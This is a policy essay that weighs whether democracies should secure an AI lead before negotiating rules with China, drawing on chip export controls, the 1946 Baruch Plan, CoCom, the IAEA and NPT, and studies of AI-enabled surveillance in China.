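# Whether democracies should secure advanced AI and its rules before authoritarian states

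## The order in which states gain advanced AI and agree on its rules

Advanced AI means AI systems at or beyond today's frontier, capable enough to affect military, economic or political power. Governments disagree about who should have such systems, what rules should govern them, and which of the two questions to settle first. Some governments, companies and scholars think democracies should gain a lead in the technology and then offer authoritarian states a share of it on agreed terms. Others want the United States and China to agree on rules before either has a decisive advantage, or want rules that every state can join from the outset. The United States faced a version of this argument in 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb and proposed international control of atomic energy.

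### Access and rules

Access covers the chips that train and run AI models, the machines that make those chips, a model's weights (the trained numbers that determine how it behaves), remote use of a model that someone else runs, and the benefits AI produces, such as a new drug. Rules cover safety, military use, repression and trade. Access and rules can change independently, though people who argue about sequence often treat them as one issue. The United States could lift its restrictions on chip sales without asking for anything in return, or the American and Chinese governments could agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions while those restrictions stayed in place.

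Some arguments concern only the rules for AI. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, written while Joe Biden was president, urged like-minded democracies to reconcile their AI regulations and base them on democratic principles. One reason it gave was that the Chinese government was working to shape international standards. Democracies could coordinate their regulations in this way without any advantage in chips.

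### Three orders

In the lead-first order, democracies build an advantage in AI and then offer rivals access or benefits in return for accepting rules. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called such a coalition an "entente" in 2024. Anthropic's 2026 policy paper on competition with China, *2028*, calls a lead over the Chinese Communist Party a "fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states. It argues that a large advantage would give Washington leverage in negotiations on AI governance and trade. It also argues that a comfortable lead allows time for caution, because in a close race companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The lead-first order works only if the lead is large and durable enough that the rival prefers the offer to catching up,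 and if the rival trusts the leader to honour the deal. The second condition is hard to meet because of what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger cannot easily bind itself to keep its promises later.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and recommends restrictions that would hurt them, so its claims need checking. Its claims about chips can be checked against outside estimates, but its claim about bargaining is harder to test. Most of *2028* is about how to get ahead, and it offers little on how being ahead would produce an agreement, beyond the expectation that a lead would bring leverage. Anthropic also rejects the image of a race with a finish line and describes an ongoing contest, which leaves it unclear when, if ever, a leader would judge itself far enough ahead to start making offers.

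In the joint-first order, rival powers agree on rules before either has a decisive advantage. Anthropic's premise that a close race makes both sides careless can support this approach, since the two could agree to be careful together. Neither has to share technology or approve of the other's government. The joint-first order works only if each side expects to gain more from mutual restraint than from trying to win, and can check that the other is complying (verification).

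In the open-club order, a founding group sets standards and admits any state that meets them. The founders don't need a lead in AI, although they have more to offer new members if they control the supply of chips. The club publishes its entry terms in advance and applies them to every state, whereas a lead-first coalition could set special terms for China. The open-club order works only if the states whose conduct matters most, above all China, gain more from membership than they lose by meeting the standards.

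A government or company can combine these positions. Anthropic, for example, supports safety talks with Chinese experts now but also believes such talks go best when the United States is far ahead.

### What a leader can withhold

Chipmaking machines are the easiest thing to keep from a rival. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light of very short wavelength, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines. The machines are enormous and few, and they need expert servicing, so governments can block new sales and also cut off maintenance of machines already in place. They do this through export controls, which are laws that restrict the sale of chips, chipmaking machines or related technology to named countries or buyers. The controls have more gaps for the older deep ultraviolet machines, and Anthropic wants tighter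 limits on both the sale and maintenance of these.

Anthropic argues that these limits will keep China's chip industry from catching up. This claim helps its case, but outside estimates also support it. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of studies by the research institute Epoch AI, includes a September 2026 estimate that China's Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia. That figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory chips.

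The chips themselves are much harder to control, because they are small and any buyer can resell them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. Smuggling can leave discrepancies in customs records. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion. American prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Epoch AI's estimate is very uncertain, but if the median is about right, perfect enforcement would have left China with about two-thirds of the compute it had.

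A Chinese company can also train models on restricted chips by renting them in another country, because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites reporting by the *Financial Times* that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published its paper in May. The obstacle to stopping these rentals is more legal than physical, since a data centre's owner can cut off a tenant.

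Developers can also copy part of a finished model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse customers, but it cannot easily prevent this. Anthropic says that Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice, and all three companies have a commercial interest in stopping it because they sell the models at issue. Anthropic notes that distillation requires a minimum amount of compute, so it cannot fully substitute for chips.

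The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. This weakens rules as well as a state's lead, because a treaty that requires developers to screen their users doesn't affect copies already on thousands of computers. Chinese companies have released many of their models as open-weight models, although according to Anthropic they are starting to keep their best ones private.

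People and ideas also cross borders. According to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, the United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

In a lead-first bargain, a government that trades access to AI for a rival's good conduct must be able to withhold that access and also to take it back if the conduct stops. Chips already sold keep working whatever the buyer later does, and a published model can never be recalled. Rented computing and remote use of a model are better instruments because the owner can switch them off. But the rival knows this too, so it has every reason to keep building its own chips and models while it uses the access.

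### Why the United States and China

Companies in the United States and China build the leading models of late 2026. The American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, twice China's total for 2024, according to The Next Web's report on the AI Index (2026). The two countries' best models were close in quality in March 2026, when the American model led by 2.7% on the comparison in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

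The gap between the United States and China is much wider in hardware and money. Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI finds that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives a lower Chinese figure, just over 5% at the end of 2025, because it counts what Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

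The substantial lead in compute that Anthropic attributes to democracies is held mostly by American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other democracies matter mainly as suppliers. ASML is Dutch, the chipmaker TSMC is Taiwanese, Samsung is South Korean, and Japanese firms also hold part of the supply chain. None of these countries has an AI developer that rivals the American ones, but the United States could not keep advanced chips from China without their cooperation.

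### Democracy as a matter of degree

Countries are democratic to different degrees, but the dispute usually treats each one as either a democracy or an authoritarian state. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) measure these differences on a scale in *Democracy Report 2026*. Their institute, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of country experts to rate political institutions and combines the ratings into a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1. The index covers the quality of elections, freedom of speech and association, and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

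V-Dem also sorts countries into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free or fair enough to be meaningful. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections, and a liberal democracy also has effective constraints on the executive and equality before the law. The table gives V-Dem's 2025 results for some countries important in AI.

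| Country | Type in 2025 | Liberal Democracy Index |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Liberal democracy | 0.77 |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | 0.74 |
| Japan | Liberal democracy | 0.73 |
| Taiwan | Liberal democracy | 0.70 |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.57 |
| Malaysia | Electoral democracy | 0.36 |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 0.36 |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.08 |
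| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 |

Malaysia and Singapore have the same score, but V-Dem classes Malaysia as a democracy and Singapore as an autocracy because it rates Malaysia's elections and political freedoms somewhat higher. V-Dem's best estimate is 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but it acknowledges that, given the error in its ratings, the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

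The American score matters most for the lead-first order, since the United States would hold most of the lead. It fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, the largest annual drop in the country's history, and V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy. Nord and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a loss of media freedom and to Congress's failure to hold the president to account. The measures of election quality did not change. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports a milder decline on a second index. The United States lost 3 points and stands at 81 out of 100, still in the "Free" category, while China scores 9. The United States still scores far above China on both indices. But the indices also show that the leading state's political character can change faster than anyone could negotiate a treaty, and a plan that entrusts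 advanced AI to democracies has to account for this possibility.

Most states belong to neither leading camp. By Epoch AI's figures, all countries other than the United States and China together hold about 18% of compute. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) describes a growing number of governments pursuing "sovereign AI" strategies, which means investing in their own chips, data and models. These states do not group themselves by regime type either. A club open only to the countries V-Dem classes as democracies would exclude the governments of about three-quarters of the world's people, including those of India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A club that admitted states based on how they use AI, whatever their constitution, could include all three, but its founders would have to decide how much domestic repression to overlook.

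### Three questions

Whether it is wise to gain a lead in AI before agreeing on rules depends partly on whether the lead can be held. The chip figures favour the United States, but it is unclear how much they show about whether its lead would last. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper based on interviews with national security leaders, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) leave open whether compute will become a decisive resource for national power and how quickly an advantage in AI would spread to others. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told them that the military effect of AI depends less on the technology than on how well armed forces absorb it. If he is right, a country could have better models and still not be the stronger power.

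It is uncertain whether democracies could use a lead in advanced AI to get authoritarian states to agree to rules. A rival might accept rules in exchange for access to the technology, or it might see being denied access as a threat and respond with more spending, more espionage or something worse.

Finally, the attempt to secure advanced AI first could either limit authoritarian rule or entrench it. Anthropic fears that AI will free authoritarian governments from their dependence on human enforcers, who can refuse orders, and that a Chinese lead would spread the means of repression abroad. But a long contest between blocs could give those governments reasons to tighten control, and give democracies reasons to excuse repression by their partners. The most extreme outcome is lock-in, a political order so hard to change that it lasts indefinitely.

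## 1945 to 1970: nuclear control offers before and after the American monopoly ended

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For the four years in between, one democracy had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, a far bigger lead than anyone claims in AI today. American officials tried to trade that monopoly for international rules but got no agreement. Their attempt is the closest historical test of securing a lead first and then negotiating rules. The nuclear agreements that lasted date from 1957 and 1968, when both superpowers had the bomb, and they required much less of their members.

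### The American offer

Some scientists wanted talks before the United States had a bomb to bargain with. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating international control of atomic energy, but both refused. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, argued in a memo for sharing scientific information and for international inspection. They expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just under five years after the memo.

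James Byrnes, Secretary of State from July 1945, took a harder line at first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the negotiations written with AI in mind, reports that he changed his mind when he found that the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviet Union. Anthropic expects a lead in AI to bring leverage. Byrnes's experience counts against that, though he had only a few months to try using the bomb this way. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the American government needed a plan to present to it.

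In March 1946, a board of consultants to the State Department finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the two officials in charge. It proposed a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still operate research reactors and power stations under licence. The board did not trust inspection alone, because an inspector at a nationally owned plant has to work out what the owner means to do with the product. If no country may own such a plant, any nationally owned one is a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the system collapsed.

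The hard part was moving from an American monopoly to international control. The chapter on the transition, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, starts from the premise that the monopoly could not last. The board expected the position to change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the Soviet test came in three and a half. The board specified only that the Authority must first get control of raw materials. It left the timing of the other steps to negotiation, including when the United States would hand over its plants, bombs and know-how. In a passage that a Soviet reader could find alarming, the board also reassured American readers that production plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would be in a "favorable position" if the plan broke down.

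President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the Commission, and Baruch presented a revised plan on 14 June 1946. His speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) prints in full, implied the following order:

1. States agree on a treaty that creates the Authority and sets out the stages by which it takes control.
2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control, with free access for its staff.
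3. It takes over the dangerous plants, and licenses and inspects everything else.
4. Penalties come into force for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and no country can veto them.
5. The United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and gives the Authority its full know-how.

Baruch's main addition was penalties. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block enforcement, and Baruch argued that a state that broke its promise should not be able to use this veto to protect itself. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for a long debate. But the United States would disarm only once the control system was "adequate" and "fully effective", and it would have had a large say in deciding when that was. Zaidi and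 Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources early, while the United States would have given up little until late and could have walked away before then.

### The Soviet reply

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament before inspection. Under his proposed convention, states would promise never to use atomic weapons, stop making and storing them, and destroy existing stocks within three months of the convention taking effect. They would also pass laws within six months to punish violators. Two committees would then work on exchanging scientific information and on methods of inspection and sanctions.

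A secret cable sent that evening, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), lists Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico as supporters of the American plan. According to the cable, Gromyko stressed unanimity without explicitly raising the veto. The Canadian delegate agreed with Baruch about the veto but thought the Commission should set procedure aside for the moment and work on what it had to settle before any authority could exist.

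Two years later, at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko defended putting the ban before inspection. He argued that inspection exists to enforce a rule, so states must adopt the rule first. He answered the objection that a country might sign and then cheat by saying that the same was true of every treaty. He also called the Baruch Plan a scheme for an international trust that American financial and industrial monopolies would control. Baruch had already argued against a ban without enforcement in his 1946 speech, saying that earlier attempts at simple renunciation had failed.

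Both governments accepted, at least in public, that a complete agreement would include a ban and some form of inspection. They disagreed about which side would be vulnerable while it took effect. Gromyko's schedule would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone had built an inspection system that could detect whether the Soviet Union was making some. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had its bombs. In a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe quote, Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, said at the time that the Soviet Union had only "two cards", the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that the United States was asking it to show both before deciding whether to go on playing.

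At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. OSTI's *International control*, part of a US Department of Energy history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, though token debate went on into 1948.

### Why the talks failed

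One explanation is that Stalin was never going to give up his own bomb. The historian David Holloway examines cables from Stalin's papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. But in November 1946 he let his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, add permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, after the Americans had attacked it for saying nothing about control. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted a coherent counterproposal to help deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. He does not take the change as a sign that Stalin and Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

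Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, but he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either. People often cite the first remark as proof of Soviet determination. Both remarks are hindsight from one of the negotiators.

The other main possible reason the talks failed is the terms the United States offered. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on historians such as Gregg Herken and Barton Bernstein, find that by mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had in international control and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda. The historian Shane Maddock goes further, treating the Baruch Plan as a propaganda ploy from the start. The United States also had a military reason to set tough terms, since it was demobilising quickly and relied on the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army in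 Europe.

Many American officials also thought they had plenty of time. Leslie Groves, the general who had directed the bomb project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet with American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". He and others believed that the Soviet Union lacked enough high-grade uranium. Officials who expected to keep the monopoly for many years had little reason to make concessions for an agreement. This is an awkward precedent for securing a lead before negotiating, because a leader that feels more secure is likely to offer less.

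Distrust over other matters made agreement on nuclear control harder. The American and Soviet governments quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, the Americans discovered Soviet atomic espionage, and Truman's cancellation of wartime aid may have hardened Soviet attitudes. Historians disagree about how much the espionage affected American policy.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that so many causes worked against an agreement that better diplomacy would probably not have helped. They give most weight to a problem neither side created, which is that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where the Soviet bomb factories were, and so what to attack. They admit that historians know less about the Soviet side than the American one. If Holloway is right about Stalin, generous terms would have failed too, but the United States never offered any, so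 nobody can be sure.

### Withholding technology: CoCom

Without an agreement, the United States relied on denying technology to its rivals. A 1946 law stopped the American government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. In late 1949 the United States and its Western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris in January 1950. Its members agreed on lists of arms, atomic equipment and industrial goods with military uses that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and they soon applied the restrictions to China too. Any member could block an exception to the lists, but CoCom had no treaty behind it, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

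CoCom lasted until 1994, so allies can keep export controls going for decades. Its members argued over the controls for most of that time, because Western European governments wanted more trade with the East than the United States did. They shortened the control lists in 1954, and in 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter rules that applied to China. Some companies also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers for making quieter submarine propellers. Soviet computing fell well behind, but CoCom's effect is hard to separate from that of central planning.

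CoCom is only half a model for the lead-first order, because it slowed a rival down without using the delay to bargain for rules. For most of its history, it had no standing offer setting out what the Soviet government could buy and on what conditions. It also came too late to affect the Soviet bomb, which Soviet scientists had tested a few months before CoCom's first meeting.

### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

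President Eisenhower tried the opposite approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. He acknowledged that the American monopoly had ended and that other countries would eventually learn to make bombs. He proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and other governments each give some uranium and bomb material to an international agency, which would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. He recommended the idea partly because it could start without a worldwide inspection system, the issue that had stalled the earlier talks.

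Eisenhower noted in his diary that the United States could contribute two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position, so he was not giving up an advantage. The Soviet government objected in 1954, correctly, that power reactors would also produce material for bombs. It nevertheless joined the negotiations, and in 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna with both superpowers as members.

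The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. It is far weaker than the body Baruch had proposed, because it owns no mines or plants that make bomb material. At first it could inspect only projects that it had assisted or that governments placed under its supervision. If it finds a violation, it reports to the Security Council, where the permanent members can still veto action. Neither superpower had to disarm. The Soviet Union agreed to join after the United States stopped insisting on the terms that had blocked agreement in 1946.

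The central store of bomb material stayed small because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. After Congress relaxed the law in 1954, the United States signed cooperation agreements with dozens of countries and supplied many of them with research reactors and enriched uranium. The Soviet Union did the same for its allies. It also helped China with nuclear weapons technology, then stopped in 1959 and withdrew its experts the next year. Chinese scientists kept the knowledge they had gained, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

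Amodei cites Atoms for Peace as a precedent for his entente, and a 2024 proposal for sharing AI on conditions is titled "Chips for Peace". The precedent fits only in part. In 1953 the United States had more bombs and better reactors than anyone else, and it offered access in return for promises. But the countries that accepted American reactors were mostly allies or uncommitted states. The Soviet Union, the main rival, had its own technology and did not need the offer.

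### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the mid-1960s Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear bombs, and the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop more countries from getting them. The Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of a treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970.

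The Non-Proliferation Treaty separates the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from all others. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer their weapons or help others make them. In Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to acquire them. Article III requires the non-nuclear states to accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities, and it forbids every member to export nuclear material to them unless the material is subject to inspection. In return, Article IV recognises the right of all members to civilian nuclear energy and commits those with the technology to share it. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race.

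Most of the world accepted inspection and agreed not to build nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian technology and a promise of disarmament with no deadline. This is the closest nuclear parallel to a lead-first bargain, since states that were ahead set terms for states that were behind. But the two main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, set those terms together, after neither could hope to exclude the other. An American coalition could not have done this alone, because any country it refused could have turned to the Soviet Union.

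Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty is only part of the reason. American security guarantees made a bomb less attractive to countries such as Japan and West Germany, and American pressure led South Korea and Taiwan to drop weapons programmes.

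Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built bombs. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors while it was a member, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty's disarmament promise had little effect for a long time. The number of warheads worldwide rose from under 40,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and fell only as the Cold War ended.

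India's test of May 1974 showed the weakness of sharing nuclear technology without inspections. Canada had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water to run it. Both deals dated from the 1950s and relied on India's promise of peaceful use, with no IAEA inspectors to check it. India was outside the NPT and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor and the plutonium. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions for sales. Through it, the United States and the Soviet Union, which had failed to agree on international ownership in 1946, agreed on what to withhold from third countries.

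Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws on the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue for a new détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. The timing of the nuclear agreements gives him some support. The United States and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963 and agreed on their first limits on long-range weapons in 1972, when each could already destroy the other. But they had also come close to war over Cuba in 1962, so fear rather than parity may have led them to agree.

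### How far the comparison with AI holds

A single historical case can show what made an offer hard to accept, but Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that it can't show that an AI offer would fail. Whether the same obstacles exist for AI depends on the technology.

A nuclear test is hard to hide. The United States learned of the 1949 Soviet test from radioactive dust that its aircraft collected, but it had not foreseen the test. Spotting an explosion is much easier than tracking the programme behind it. The largest AI data centres are also easy to find, since they cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a city. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies on this visibility in proposing AI counterparts to the IAEA and the NPT. But a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a dangerous model. Inspectors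 would need access to the chips or their records, and a government might fear, much as Stalin did, that such access would expose its secrets.

*Dual use.* Nuclear technology has civilian and military uses, but officials can measure and count uranium and plutonium. Even so, the experts of 1946 seriously misjudged where to draw the line, hoping that "denatured" fuel would be useless for bombs when it was not. Regulators have a harder job with AI, because a model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can help an attacker find them too. Several governments have used the computing power spent on training as a rough proxy for danger. Belfield defends this by arguing that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, but concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the approach. AI is also already part of the ordinary economy,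 which nuclear energy was not in 1946, so broad restrictions would cost the economy far more.

The American government owned the bombs and factories that Baruch offered to give up, but companies own the AI chips and models that a president might offer China. An offer would need their consent or a law to compel them, and they would have money at stake in the terms. Private ownership could also make an offer easier to carry out. A company can sell remote use of a model within days under a government licence, while a reactor takes years to build.

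Soviet spies obtained details of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. The board of 1946 relied on this gap between knowing how to make a bomb and being able to produce one when it judged that early disclosures would not end the American lead. With AI, a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Chips are therefore a closer parallel to bomb material than models are. AI supplies may be easier to control than nuclear supplies. According to Belfield, each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But that concentration helps less after chips are sold, as their smuggling into China has shown.

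*Speed of change.* The nuclear arms race was fast by the standards of its time. Zaidi and Dafoe report fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Yet the basic materials stayed the same, and inspectors trained in the 1960s could still use their methods decades later. Belfield calculates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2 four years earlier, and he thought another 10,000-fold increase possible by 2030. Even at that slower rate, the amount would grow about a hundredfold in the time between Eisenhower's speech and a working IAEA, so a treaty with fixed technical limits would be out of date before it came into force.

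Nuclear weapons also reached a point where more of them brought little extra advantage. Once each superpower could absorb an attack and still destroy the other, both could accept limits without fearing that a small difference in numbers would be fatal. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point of this kind for AI. If there isn't one, the leading country has less reason to stop and offer a deal, and the country behind has more reason to fear how the leader would use the time it gained from one.

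## Since 2017: evidence on whether AI helps authoritarian governments stay in power

The case for keeping advanced AI from authoritarian states until they accept rules depends partly on what those states would do with it at home. A dictator needs informers, censors, police and soldiers to watch, judge and jail a whole population, and any of them can shirk, leak or refuse. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people in 1989 and had well over 150,000 part-time informers in a country of 16 million. Its officers knew a great deal about the opposition, but when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

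AI could reduce a ruler's dependence on all these people. Cameras with facial recognition can do some of the watching that informers did, and software can pick out whom the police should question. Armed machines might one day replace soldiers who would refuse to fire. Nearly all the evidence so far is about surveillance and choosing whom to target. No government has replaced such soldiers with machines, so Anthropic's concern that rulers might no longer need human enforcers is still a forecast.

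### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues made the most careful measurements of whether Chinese police buy facial recognition because of protests, and whether it then reduces protest. They matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a global database of news reports, with government purchasing records by place and date. Among almost three million contracts, they found about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

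When unrest in a prefecture (the administrative level below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to the unrest. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after a purchase, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of recruits had desk jobs rather than patrols. This is direct evidence for only a small part of the mechanism, because a department that hires fewer patrol officers still has many.

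It is harder to tell whether the technology works. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues got around this with the weather. Thunder, rain and wind affect whether people turn out on a day when protest is already spreading elsewhere in China, and no police chief controls them. The economists used weather records to predict unrest in each prefecture and quarter, then tested whether the same weather produced less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition. In simplified form, their equation is:

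Unrest = a × (AI stock) + b × (protest weather) + c × (protest weather × AI stock) + controls

All quantities are in standard deviations, and the AI stock is what police had bought up to the previous quarter. The estimate of b is about 0.92, so weather that favours protest brings more protest. The estimate of c is about −0.23, so one additional standard deviation of facial recognition cuts the effect of the weather by 25%, from 0.92 to 0.69. Where police had also bought cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without the software had no detectable effect.

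The weather is random, but prefectures that bought more security AI may have differed in other ways, such as having more capable officials. To check this, Beraja and colleagues ran the same test on AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside security, and found no clear reduction in unrest. Past unrest and past police hiring did not explain the result either. These checks make a causal effect plausible but do not prove it. The estimate is also imprecise, and in the baseline version it is significant only at the 10% level.

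Even if the effect is real, fewer local protests do not necessarily mean that a regime will last longer. Beraja and colleagues reject the idea that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. The data also end before the largest recent test, in November 2022, when crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other heavily watched cities protested against pandemic lockdowns. Police used phone data and cameras to track down participants afterwards, but surveillance had not stopped people from protesting, and the government dropped its lockdown policy within weeks.

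In the second half of *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues study companies that won their first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest. Over the next two years, each produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. These companies were also about three times as likely to start exporting as those whose first contract came from a non-security agency in a similar place. The likely reason is that a police contract brings money and a huge supply of government video, which a company can use to train other products.

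This finding is evidence against the common view that dictatorships stifle innovation, and so against expecting China to fall behind on its own. However, it covers only facial recognition, a branch of AI in which the state is the customer and owns the data. Facial recognition also needs far less computing power than today's largest language models. Chinese companies already had the four most accurate systems in an American government ranking that Beraja and colleagues cite, so limits on advanced chips came too late to keep this technology from China.

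### Xinjiang

The harshest documented use of surveillance technology is in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch and a German security firm reverse-engineered the phone app that officers use with it and published their findings in 2019. The app prompted officers to investigate people who used unusually large amounts of electricity, avoided their neighbours or had stopped using a smartphone. According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called education and training, and detained another 706 on criminal charges.

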